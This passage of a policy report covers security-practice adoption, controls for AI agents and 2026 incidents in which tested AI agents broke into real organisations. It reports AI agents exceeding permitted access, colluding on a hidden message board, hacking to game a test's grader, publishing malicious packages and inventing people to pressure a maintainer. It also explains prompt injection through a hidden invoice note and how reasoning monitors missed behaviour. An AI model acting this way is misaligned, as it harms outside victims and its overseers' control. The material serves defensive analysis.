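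GAO measured preparation rather than deployment, and its audit ended in September 2025, nine months before the new memo. The audit therefore shows how agencies responded to OMB's 2022 guidance. Unclear responsibility may explain part of that response, since GAO had reported in November 2024 that nobody was in charge of carrying out the national strategy. The 2026 order gave that job to OMB and the National Cyber Director, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Ordinary web traffic may be well ahead of the agencies' internal systems, because Chrome and Firefox already offer post-quantum key exchange by default.

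Still, an official who spends money on this now will probably have left the job long before anyone knows whether it was necessary. The NSA has tried to give officials more immediate reasons to act. In *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 2 December the agency's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications, and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A manager buying equipment can act on the second warning without knowing when a quantum computer will be able to break today's encryption.

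### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

| Practice | Trigger | Who had to act | Who paid | US mandate | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | No single breach | Site owners, or hosting companies for them | Sponsors, hosting companies and site owners | Agencies' public sites, 2015 | 98.6% of human requests at Cloudflare, July 2026; about 80% of Firefox page loads, December 2025 |
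| DNSSEC | Flaw disclosed in 2008 | Domain operators, registries and internet providers | Each its own costs | Agencies' domains, 2008 | 7% secure delegation and 36% validation, 2025 |
| "C2 by '92" | None | Operating system makers | Makers, and the government for its evaluators | Agencies with national security information, 1987 | 32 C2 evaluations, 1984 to 1998 |
| Microsoft's programme | Worms of 2001 | One company | Microsoft | None | Company-wide, with no yearly figures |
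| Post-quantum encryption | None so far | Agencies and their suppliers | Mostly agencies | Plans due in 2026, migration by 2030 to 2035 | None of 24 agencies fully prepared, 2025 |

HTTPS and Microsoft's programme spread fastest, and in both cases a few organisations could act for many others. Squarespace could encrypt millions of sites without asking their owners to do anything, and Microsoft could change the software that most offices used. DNSSEC needs separate decisions by domain operators, registries and internet providers, and in the post-quantum migration every agency has to search its own systems. Zero trust is closer to these slow cases, since each organisation has to list its own devices and set its own access rules.

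The organisations that acted quickly also had something to gain soon, or something to lose. Sites that adopted HTTPS avoided browser warnings, and Microsoft was trying to keep its customers. A domain owner who adopts DNSSEC sees no difference when it works, and the domain may become unreachable if it fails. Ease of adoption helps too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DNSSEC software has become much easier to use and adoption has barely sped up.

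Triggering incidents are a poor guide to whether a security practice spreads. HTTPS spread without one, and DNSSEC stayed rare despite a DNS flaw that threatened nearly everyone online. The worms did prompt Microsoft to act, where the people embarrassed by the failure could also order the remedy. The people at risk from the DNS flaw were mostly bank customers and other internet users, who could not sign a domain or configure a resolver.

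The table doesn't show that mandates slow adoption, even though the three disappointing cases all had one that covered their main users or a large government market. Governments tend to issue mandates for practices that aren't spreading by themselves, so mandates and slow adoption would appear together even if every mandate helped. "C2 by '92" probably increased the number of evaluations. But these mandates failed to reach the people outside government whose cooperation the practice needed, or to make sure that officials counted what protected computers.

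Five cases can't firmly establish any of this, because there are more plausible causes than cases and several explanations fit equally well. The measurements aren't comparable either, since they variously count page loads, domains, evaluations and agency plans. Calling post-quantum migration slow may be premature, since it is in its first year under a new mandate. The sample also leaves out proposals that nobody took up, because all five practices were important enough for someone to write their history. Some of the missing proposals may have had free tools and powerful sponsors.

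The comparison between HTTPS and DNSSEC deserves the most weight, because they spread over the same internet in the same years and had similar problems with manual work. It may soon be tested, if ICANN approves automation for .com. If the share of signed domains then climbs steeply, manual work was probably the main obstacle to DNSSEC. If the share hardly moves, browser warnings and other pressure on site owners probably mattered more to HTTPS than free certificates did.

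## Safety controls for AI agents and how widely they are used

Companies began using AI agents before anyone had agreed on how to control them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a February survey by the industry association, found that 40 percent of organisations had agents in production and another 31 percent were testing them. That month, NIST was only starting to ask the public what a project on agent identity should cover. Many of the necessary controls already exist, several thanks to zero trust, but surveys suggest that most organisations apply them unevenly.

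### An agent with too much access

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a company whose developers save time by running a new purchasing agent on an existing service account (an account for a program instead of a person) with broad permissions over purchasing. The agent reads email, checks suppliers' terms and places orders unattended. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has placed orders that broke company policy and renewed contracts at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data, and the finance system approved those changes automatically. Investigators have to piece together what happened from chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

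In this story, the agent does the damage without an attacker, using permissions that its developers gave it. Anyone who could influence the agent could use the same permissions. Outsiders don't need a password to influence it, because an agent that handles orders or invoices has to read what strangers send it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in text that an agent will read. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the contents of an email as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Suppose a fraudster sends the finance department's invoice agent a document that looks like an invoice from a regular supplier. In white letters on a white background, it also says that the supplier has changed banks and that the account number in the database needs updating before payment. A clerk wouldn't see this note, but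 the agent reads it and may act on it.

The payment would probably pass a zero trust check, because the agent is using valid credentials to pay a supplier it is allowed to pay. What Darapaneni and colleagues call action control covers whether anyone at the company wants this particular payment.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guide, also rejects checking an agent's identity once and trusting it for the rest of the session. NIST's 2020 zero trust design allowed some of this, since a login "sometime recently" could count as a check. That was reasonable for employees, whose aims rarely change within a few hours, but an agent's aims can change as soon as it opens the next email.

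Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and companies can add filters that look for them. Both reduce the risk, but an attacker can keep rewording the message until one gets through. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, Baron (2026) found that 81 percent of IT and security professionals agreed that a manipulated prompt could make an agent reveal passwords or other credentials. They were judging what could happen, and many may never have seen it. Still, a company that accepts the possibility has to limit what an agent can do if it follows planted instructions.

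### What each control stops and what it costs

The simplest control is to give the invoice agent its own account. Its payments then appear in the records under its name, and the company can disable that account without locking out an employee or another program. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that people were giving agents their own credentials, so logs can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. A separate account doesn't prevent a bad payment, but most other controls depend on it. For instance, a company can't narrow the permissions of an agent that shares an account with the payroll software.

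Giving an agent a separate identity mainly takes staff time. Baron asked how long it took to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent. Seventeen percent of respondents said less than a day, 27 percent said four days or more, and 32 percent did not know. Four days is reasonable for one important agent, but at that rate two hundred agents would take 800 working days, more than three years of one engineer's time, and reusing an existing account starts to look attractive.

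Next, the company can limit the account's permissions. The invoice agent needs to read the supplier database but not change it, and the company could let it schedule payments only against approved orders. The hidden note about new bank details would then have no effect, and neither would the data "fix" in Bradshaw's story, though the agent might still pay the same invoice twice.

Permissions can also expire with the task. A program often proves its right of access with a token, a temporary digital pass, and many tokens work for anyone who copies them. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of agents that finish a task in 2 minutes but hold tokens valid for 15. Each token stays open to theft for 13 minutes after the task is done, or 87 percent of its life. For 100 agents each doing 1,000 tasks a day, the association calculates more than 21,000 hours of needless exposure. That total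 looks too high, because an agent would need 33 hours to do 1,000 two-minute tasks one after another, but the 87 percent figure doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

Narrow permissions make an agent less useful when its work is hard to predict. If an invoice arrives in a foreign currency, the agent may need an exchange-rate service that nobody thought to give it access to. It then has to stop until someone widens its permissions or finishes the job by hand. Staff who deal with such interruptions every day will be tempted to grant more access than the agent needs. Short-lived tokens create a different problem, because every agent stops working if the service that issues the tokens fails.

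Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it can reach only chosen files and addresses. If the agent follows a planted instruction to upload the supplier list to an unknown website, the sandbox blocks the connection. But the sandbox has to allow the connections that the job requires, so an invoice agent that may send email could still email the supplier list, unless another rule limits who receives its messages. The sandbox also prevents some legitimate work, such as looking up a new supplier's website.

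Human approval is the most direct protection against an action that the agent is allowed to take but nobody wants. For example, a clerk who knows the supplier might telephone to check before accepting new bank details. If the agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and each approval takes three minutes, approving them all would take 50 hours a month, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. Approving only the 50 largest would take two and a half hours. A fraudster who guesses the threshold can ask for slightly less, so the company would also want a limit on total payments to any new account. The approver needs to see the original documents, because a deceived agent's summary may repeat the false details.

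Logging lets investigators reconstruct what went wrong, though it prevents nothing by itself. An agent's log has to include its payments, what it had read, which tools it used and on whose behalf it was acting. These records take up storage, and they need protection of their own because they contain suppliers' bank details. Cost was one of OMB's reasons for cancelling its logging rules for US agencies in May 2026.

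Monitoring software uses similar information while the agent is working. For example, it could pause the agent after three changes of bank details in an hour. Too low a threshold delays legitimate payments and annoys suppliers, but a patient fraudster can stay below one that is too high. A single false invoice made to resemble the previous month's may not stand out.

Finally, the company needs a way to stop the agent. In Baron's survey, 49 percent of organisations said they could disable the agent's identity, 49 percent could revoke its active tokens, and 42 percent could shut down the environment it ran in. Shutting down the environment does not cancel a token that an intruder has copied, and disabling a shared account also stops whatever else uses it. Stopping an agent also does not undo its work. It may already have sent a payment, or marked an invoice as paid without sending the money.

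None of these controls is enough on its own for the invoice agent. The cheapest effective combination is probably to give the agent a separate user account that can't edit bank details and have a person approve any payment to a bank account the company hasn't used before. Together, these would stop the hidden-note fraud even if the model followed the note's instructions, and they would delay few ordinary payments.

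### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre issued a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asks how zero trust should apply to agents, how to set least privilege for a program whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent might convey what it intends to do. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that NIST plans to draw on its 2020 zero trust standard but has left out external agents from untrusted sources. NIST's project would cover the company's own invoice agent, but not an unknown supplier's agent that sends it an invoice.

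NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 based partly on those responses, describes bad habits that are returning with agents. People share their credentials with agents. Developers give agents keys that stay valid for months and leave those keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Companies give agents broad access, for example by running them on employees' computers under the employees' own accounts. An agent run this way can impersonate the employee and use nearly everything the employee can. For agents that have to run locally, the post recommends a sandbox or a secured "harness", software that constrains the model from outside.

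Its fifth warning is about relying too much on human approval, a departure by NIST from the common advice to keep a person involved. The post compares the problem to an attack on multi-factor login in which an intruder sends an employee repeated approval requests until she accepts one to make them stop. Employees who receive constant requests from an agent may likewise learn to click "allow" without reading. The action would then be recorded as authorised by a person, although nobody had really considered it. As one remedy, AI companies are developing a "flight plan", which lets a person approve the agent's planned actions in advance instead of one by one.

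*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, appeared on 27 October. It gives principles for designing these systems, after the first post covered habits to avoid. NIST also presented zero trust as a list of tenets in 2020, and much of its thinking about agents comes from that work. The table below compares the main ideas in the concept paper and the August post with the 2020 design.

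| Idea | Relation to zero trust |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity and credentials | Taken from zero trust, which already covered programs that request access |
| An agent gets only the access its task needs | Taken from zero trust, though the task is harder to define in advance |
| Credentials last a short time and work only for a particular service | An extension of zero trust's access decisions for each session |
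| A separate component decides on access | Taken from zero trust, where the policy engine does this |
| An agent's identity is tied to the person or system operating it | Builds on older standards for delegating access |
| Authority shrinks when one agent passes work to another | Mostly new |
| An agent conveys the intent behind an action | New |
| Designers limit how often an agent asks for approval | New for agents, based on experience with login requests |

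The borrowed ideas are also the ones with working technology. NIST recommends OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, and SPIFFE, which issues identities to programs. An addition to OAuth can bind a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. But standards for passing authority along a chain of agents are still developing. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to check a supplier's tax number, the second agent should be able to look up that number but should not inherit the right to make payments.

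Conveying intent is the hardest of the new ideas, because a deceived agent may report a purpose that sounds legitimate. If the invoice agent wrongly concludes from the hidden note that the supplier has changed banks, it will report that it is correcting an account number. The system has to check that report against something the attacker can't influence, such as the original order.

Some readers of the August post thought it relied too heavily on identity. One commented that an agent can drift from what its owner wanted, by changing tools or handing work to another agent, even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. This is a fair criticism of identity checks as a complete solution, but NIST doesn't present them as one. It calls established practice a foundation for later protocols. Identity checks are still needed because no one can judge whether an agent should have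 acted without knowing which agent it was.

NIST's project is at an early stage. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "Super Intelligence" (SI), the US government's new term for AI. The centre has published a summary of the comments and a resource hub, but it is still collecting feedback and has not yet produced a draft project description. Some related guidance is finished. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that agencies and cloud providers received recommendations in September on issuing, checking and revoking tokens. In *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says that agencies themselves have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

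### What the surveys measured

The most detailed figures come from three surveys that the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2026. Companies that sell security or identity software paid for all three. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, sponsored Baron's survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, sponsored *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which had 445 respondents in September and November 2025. Aembit and Zenity helped write the questions for their surveys, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The identity company Strata commissioned the third survey, which found agents in production at 40 percent of organisations.

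| Control | Organisations reporting it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have their own dedicated identity | 36% | Baron |
| An agent's own permissions usually determine its access | 18% | Baron |
| Credentials change continuously or with each use | 20% | Baron |
| A person approves or reviews high-impact actions | 53% | Baron |
| Software checks high-impact actions as they happen | 32% | Baron |
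| Very confident of revoking an agent's access rapidly | 29% | Baron |
| A real-time register of agents | 21% | Cloud Security Alliance |

Human approval is the most common control in the table and the one NIST warned against overusing. Companies probably start there because a manager can require staff approval for large payments today, whereas separate identities and short-lived tokens need engineers.

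These percentages count organisations, so the share of agents under control could be much lower. When Baron asked how an agent's identity was typically represented, respondents could choose several answers. Besides the 36 percent with dedicated identities, 43 percent reported shared service accounts and 31 percent said that agents acted under a human user's identity. A company with one invoice agent that has its own identity and two hundred other agents on a shared account could be counted in both the 36 percent and the 43 percent.

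Sponsors and analysts also have some choice over which answers to emphasise. Baron's summary reports that only 22 percent of organisations applied their access rules to agents "very consistently". Another 32 percent answered "mostly consistently", so a less alarming summary could have reported that 54 percent were at least mostly consistent. The summary also states that 68 percent can't clearly distinguish the actions of agents from those of people. That figure covers everyone except the 32 percent who could do so "very clearly" in the detailed results, so it may include respondents who could do so fairly well.

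The Zenity survey's best-known result is that 53 percent of organisations have had agents exceed their "intended permissions". This could mean that an agent got round a technical barrier, or that it used access its owner had granted by mistake. The second is far more common in ordinary software and is mainly a configuration failure. Exceeding intended permissions is a much looser category than control incidents as US guidance defined them in October 2026. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called such violations routine for nine in ten organisations, apparently because only 8 percent said their agents never exceeded their permissions. But another 39 percent neither reported a violation nor ruled one out, and some of them probably did not know whether one had occurred.

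If the respondents were a random sample, the 22 percent and the 53 percent could each be off by about 5 percentage points either way by chance. But people who answer an online survey about agent security are unlikely to be a random sample. They may work at companies that take the subject unusually seriously or that have just had a bad experience with it.

The most believable answers in Baron's survey may be the "don't know" responses, since security professionals have little reason to feign ignorance. A third of respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 16 percent did not know how an agent's access was usually decided.

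Nobody seems to have published an independent count of the controls that companies use on their agents. Academic indexes of agents mainly record what developers disclose, which can show that a control is available but not that a customer has switched it on. An auditor could learn more by picking twenty agents at random from a company's systems and checking whether each had its own account, which permissions it had never used, and how long staff took to shut it down. The company would first need a list of its agents, and most companies in the Strata survey did not have an up-to-date one.

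### Agents are spreading faster than their controls

The three surveys disagree on how common agents are. In the Strata survey, 40 percent of organisations had them in production, while in Baron's only 15 percent said they did not. Adoption may have grown between the two surveys, but probably not by that much. "Agent" can mean anything from a scheduled program that calls a language model to a system that negotiates with suppliers, and a vendor's customers may apply the word broadly.

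On either figure, agents are much more widely used than the basic controls. Adding organisations that were testing agents or planned to deploy them within a year raises the Strata figure from 40 to 90 percent. For real-time registers, adding the 32 percent that planned to build one raises the figure from 21 to 53 percent. These totals assume that every organisation carries out its plans, and the history of zero trust gives reason to doubt that for the registers. Departments have less incentive to register agents than to deploy them, because registration adds paperwork without speeding up their work.

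Many agents also start without the security team's knowledge. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Zenity, 54 percent of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, and 31 percent had formally adopted a policy on using agents. An employee can connect an agent to her work email in a few minutes. A policy wouldn't prevent this, but without one she may not know that her employer objects.

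Consumers have even less protection, because they have no security team. Someone who wants an agent to book travel might give it access to her email and a payment card. The email access is more dangerous. Most websites reset passwords by email, so an agent that can read her inbox could get into many of her other accounts. Strangers can also attempt prompt injection by emailing her. She could insist on approving every purchase, but that would leave her with some of the work she wanted the agent to do.

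NIST warns that if a customer has given an agent her password, the shop may be unable to tell which of them is placing an order. In a dispute, she could truthfully say that she never ordered the item, even though someone logged in correctly and paid for it. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early phases of work on credentials that would identify an agent and link it to its user. The post reports broad agreement that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

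No figures seem to exist on how many consumers limit what their agents can do. The agents' default settings probably matter more than users' own precautions, much as hosting companies brought HTTPS to millions of small sites whose owners did nothing. A company that makes a popular agent could protect all its users at once by requiring confirmation for every payment to a new recipient, but it could also leave confirmation off because customers find it annoying.

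### The agent security market

Companies already sell most of these controls. *Emerging Agentic Identity Access Platforms (AIAP)*, by the market analysis firm SACR, names the product category and describes it as a new "Okta + SailPoint for Agents", after two established identity companies. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has also entered the market. According to Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, its Open Agent Safety Platform combines controls that operate while an agent is running with optional monitoring in the hardware. Hardware monitoring could help if an agent or an intruder interferes with the software that monitors the agent.

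Customers appear willing to pay for agent security. In the Strata survey, 40 percent of organisations said they were raising their identity and security budgets because of agents, 34 percent said they were creating a separate budget for agents, and 26 percent planned no change. However, Strata stands to gain from this spending, and the organisations may not spend the money as planned. Buyers of zero trust products often had to take the money from existing budgets, as US agencies did at first.

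Vendors are also helping to shape the common approach to agent identity, which could lead to vendor capture. The password manager company 1Password writes that it is working with AI developers, standards bodies and startups on a common approach. It also argues that real-time zero trust matters even more when an agent can reach customer data or infrastructure. The advice is reasonable, but it also suits a company that sells access management products. At least four comments on NIST's August post promoted the commenter's own product or company. So far the official work favours open standards that any vendor can implement, which gives buyers some protection. Buyers would have more protection if NIST had a finished design to compare products against.

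Someone has to configure even a good product, and companies differ on whose job that is. In Baron's survey, 28 percent said the security team decided how agents get access, 21 percent named developers, 19 percent named the IT department and 9 percent said nobody clearly did. Fifteen percent did not know who would be responsible if an agent did something unintended.

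## The agent incidents of 2026 and the official response

Responsibility for an agent's unintended actions became a practical matter in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. By early August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reported similar incidents, which also happened during tests. At OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the tests measured how well models could attack computers, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

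### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the infrastructure that runs its live service. The company did not know whose system it was and had notified law enforcement. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own computers instead.

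OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models four days later. On 19 July an alert about its research systems led staff to ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit software flaws. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and took full control of at least one machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and limited internal data. Outside Hugging Face, they entered a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and used other people's accounts on several services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the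 agents could also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own internal systems, although OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

The best account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how ExploitGym marked their answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents had already got the expected answer by cheating, but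 believed the marking program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.
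- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, staff discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and resumed testing two days later.

Agents first ran commands at Hugging Face 14 days after the June alert. OpenAI's monitoring had therefore worked, and the company could have stopped the run, but its staff did not recognise how serious the activity was. OpenAI has since made the decision to pause activity less dependent on judgement. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

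### Anthropic, Meta and AISI

Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered 141,006 test runs and described three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had left the connection open.

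In the most serious incident, a Claude model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Another model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. A third model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

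The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Since neither victims nor developers can be relied on to notice such incidents, laboratories that have searched less thoroughly may have had some that nobody knows about.

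Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third such case in recent weeks. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner for the model's internet access. Meta compared the event to incidents other developers had reported, in a statement quoted by Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

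The AISI incident was different because the agents had permission to use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to measure what models could do with the tools a human attacker would have. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs. They later found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

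Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 percent), while the other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in some runs.

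### Disputes over disclosure

Many people thought OpenAI was disclosing too little. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's 23-page report with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first announcement.

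Some delay was reasonable. Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the three incidents, then withdrew part of its explanation in September because it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. But OpenAI could have released the dates and the earlier warnings without interpreting the models' behaviour.

Outside investigators could settle only some of the open questions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not investigate the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's handling of the matter. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that the text notes any removal important to their conclusions. Their work is strong evidence about what the agents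 did that week, but it can't explain why staff let the June run continue.

METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. Its agreement with Anthropic comes closer to that. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

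Other complaints concerned people who might not have known they were affected. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* pointed out that one victim had not heard from Anthropic when the company disclosed the incidents, and that the incidents raised questions about liability. In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) accused OpenAI of keeping quiet about a separate incident.

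The incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although some commentators suspected that the developers were advertising how powerful their models were, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted. The companies do benefit from that reputation. However, Hugging Face had reported a crime before anyone connected it with OpenAI, and a government institute found similar behaviour in its own tests.

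### Faulty tests or misbehaving models

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. There is a good case for this view, since the models had instructions to attack, nobody had told them which systems were off limits, and the only information they had about the internet was false. AISI also had not told its agents what they must not do online, and some of its tasks wrongly appeared to have no legitimate solution. The security vendor Sophos concluded that operators have to contain their agents, because giving an agent permission to attack one target does not keep it away from others. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

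This explanation works less well for OpenAI, whose agents got past barriers it had deliberately put in place. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data. The test conditions therefore made the attack possible but did not force every agent to take part.

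Anthropic changed its view after further experiments. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited what it had seen. When they made the surroundings look more real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. These rates may not apply to real systems, because this time the models correctly said they were in a simulation.

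In these incidents, the models mostly used unapproved means to pursue the goals people had set, which does not show that they had secret aims. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, and AISI also attributed its agents' behaviour to the task they had been given. OpenAI's case is a partial exception, since some agents put their own tasks at risk to help others cheat.

The two explanations are compatible, and which matters more depends on what one wants to prevent. Better isolation would probably have prevented most of these incidents. But a company that deploys agents can't count on perfect isolation, given that US agencies have spent years failing to complete lists of their own equipment. It also needs a model that behaves acceptably when it finds a gap in the isolation.

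Ordinary customers have protections that the testers had removed. OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. It also estimated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitoring. Anthropic reported that a comparable monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors caught the behaviour. Nobody has published how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and AISI saw no clear indication of it outside testing.

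### The White House Accord

The organisations involved changed their own practices first. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic set security requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. AISI paused its riskiest tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its work after tightening internet access and adding monitoring during tests.

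On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so "super intelligence agents" in later US documents simply means AI agents.

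The Accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors may check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

Outsiders can easily verify that a company has hired an auditor, but the audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. An auditor who sees only policies would learn about as much as GAO did from agencies' zero trust plans. One with access to transcripts, alerts and staff could have found the June warning at OpenAI and asked why the run continued.

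### The October guidance

In October 2026, three US government bodies published a guide to incidents like those of the summer. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It adds that the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. All ten practices are voluntary:

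1. Design and implement technical controls.
2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond.
3. Monitor for unexpected activity.
4. Test the monitoring systems and protect them from interference.
5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence.
6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity.
7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
8. Coordinate with the people and organisations affected.
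9. Notify the government.
10. Share information publicly.

The guide defines a control incident as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to set the limits of a task or keep people in charge. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

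"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. If a fraudster uses a hidden note to get a company's invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details, that is a security breach but not primarily a control incident. If the agent changes the details on its own initiative while tidying the database, that is probably a control incident, provided the change is significant and breaks the company's rules. Because the supplier loses the same money in both cases, the company needs a record of what the agent read before it acted to tell them apart.

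The definition includes implicit policies, so it covers the AISI incident, where nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. But a company that wants to avoid reporting an incident could use this breadth to argue that its instructions had never ruled out what the agent did. The agencies have also postponed setting a common severity scale, so two laboratories could classify the same event differently.

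The guide lists zero trust as established good practice, alongside managing credentials carefully and using several layers of defence. Its first technical recommendation is least privilege for every agent. Another is that organisations should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. This resembles NIST's 2020 advice to treat a network as already compromised, except that the potential intruder is now a program the organisation runs itself.

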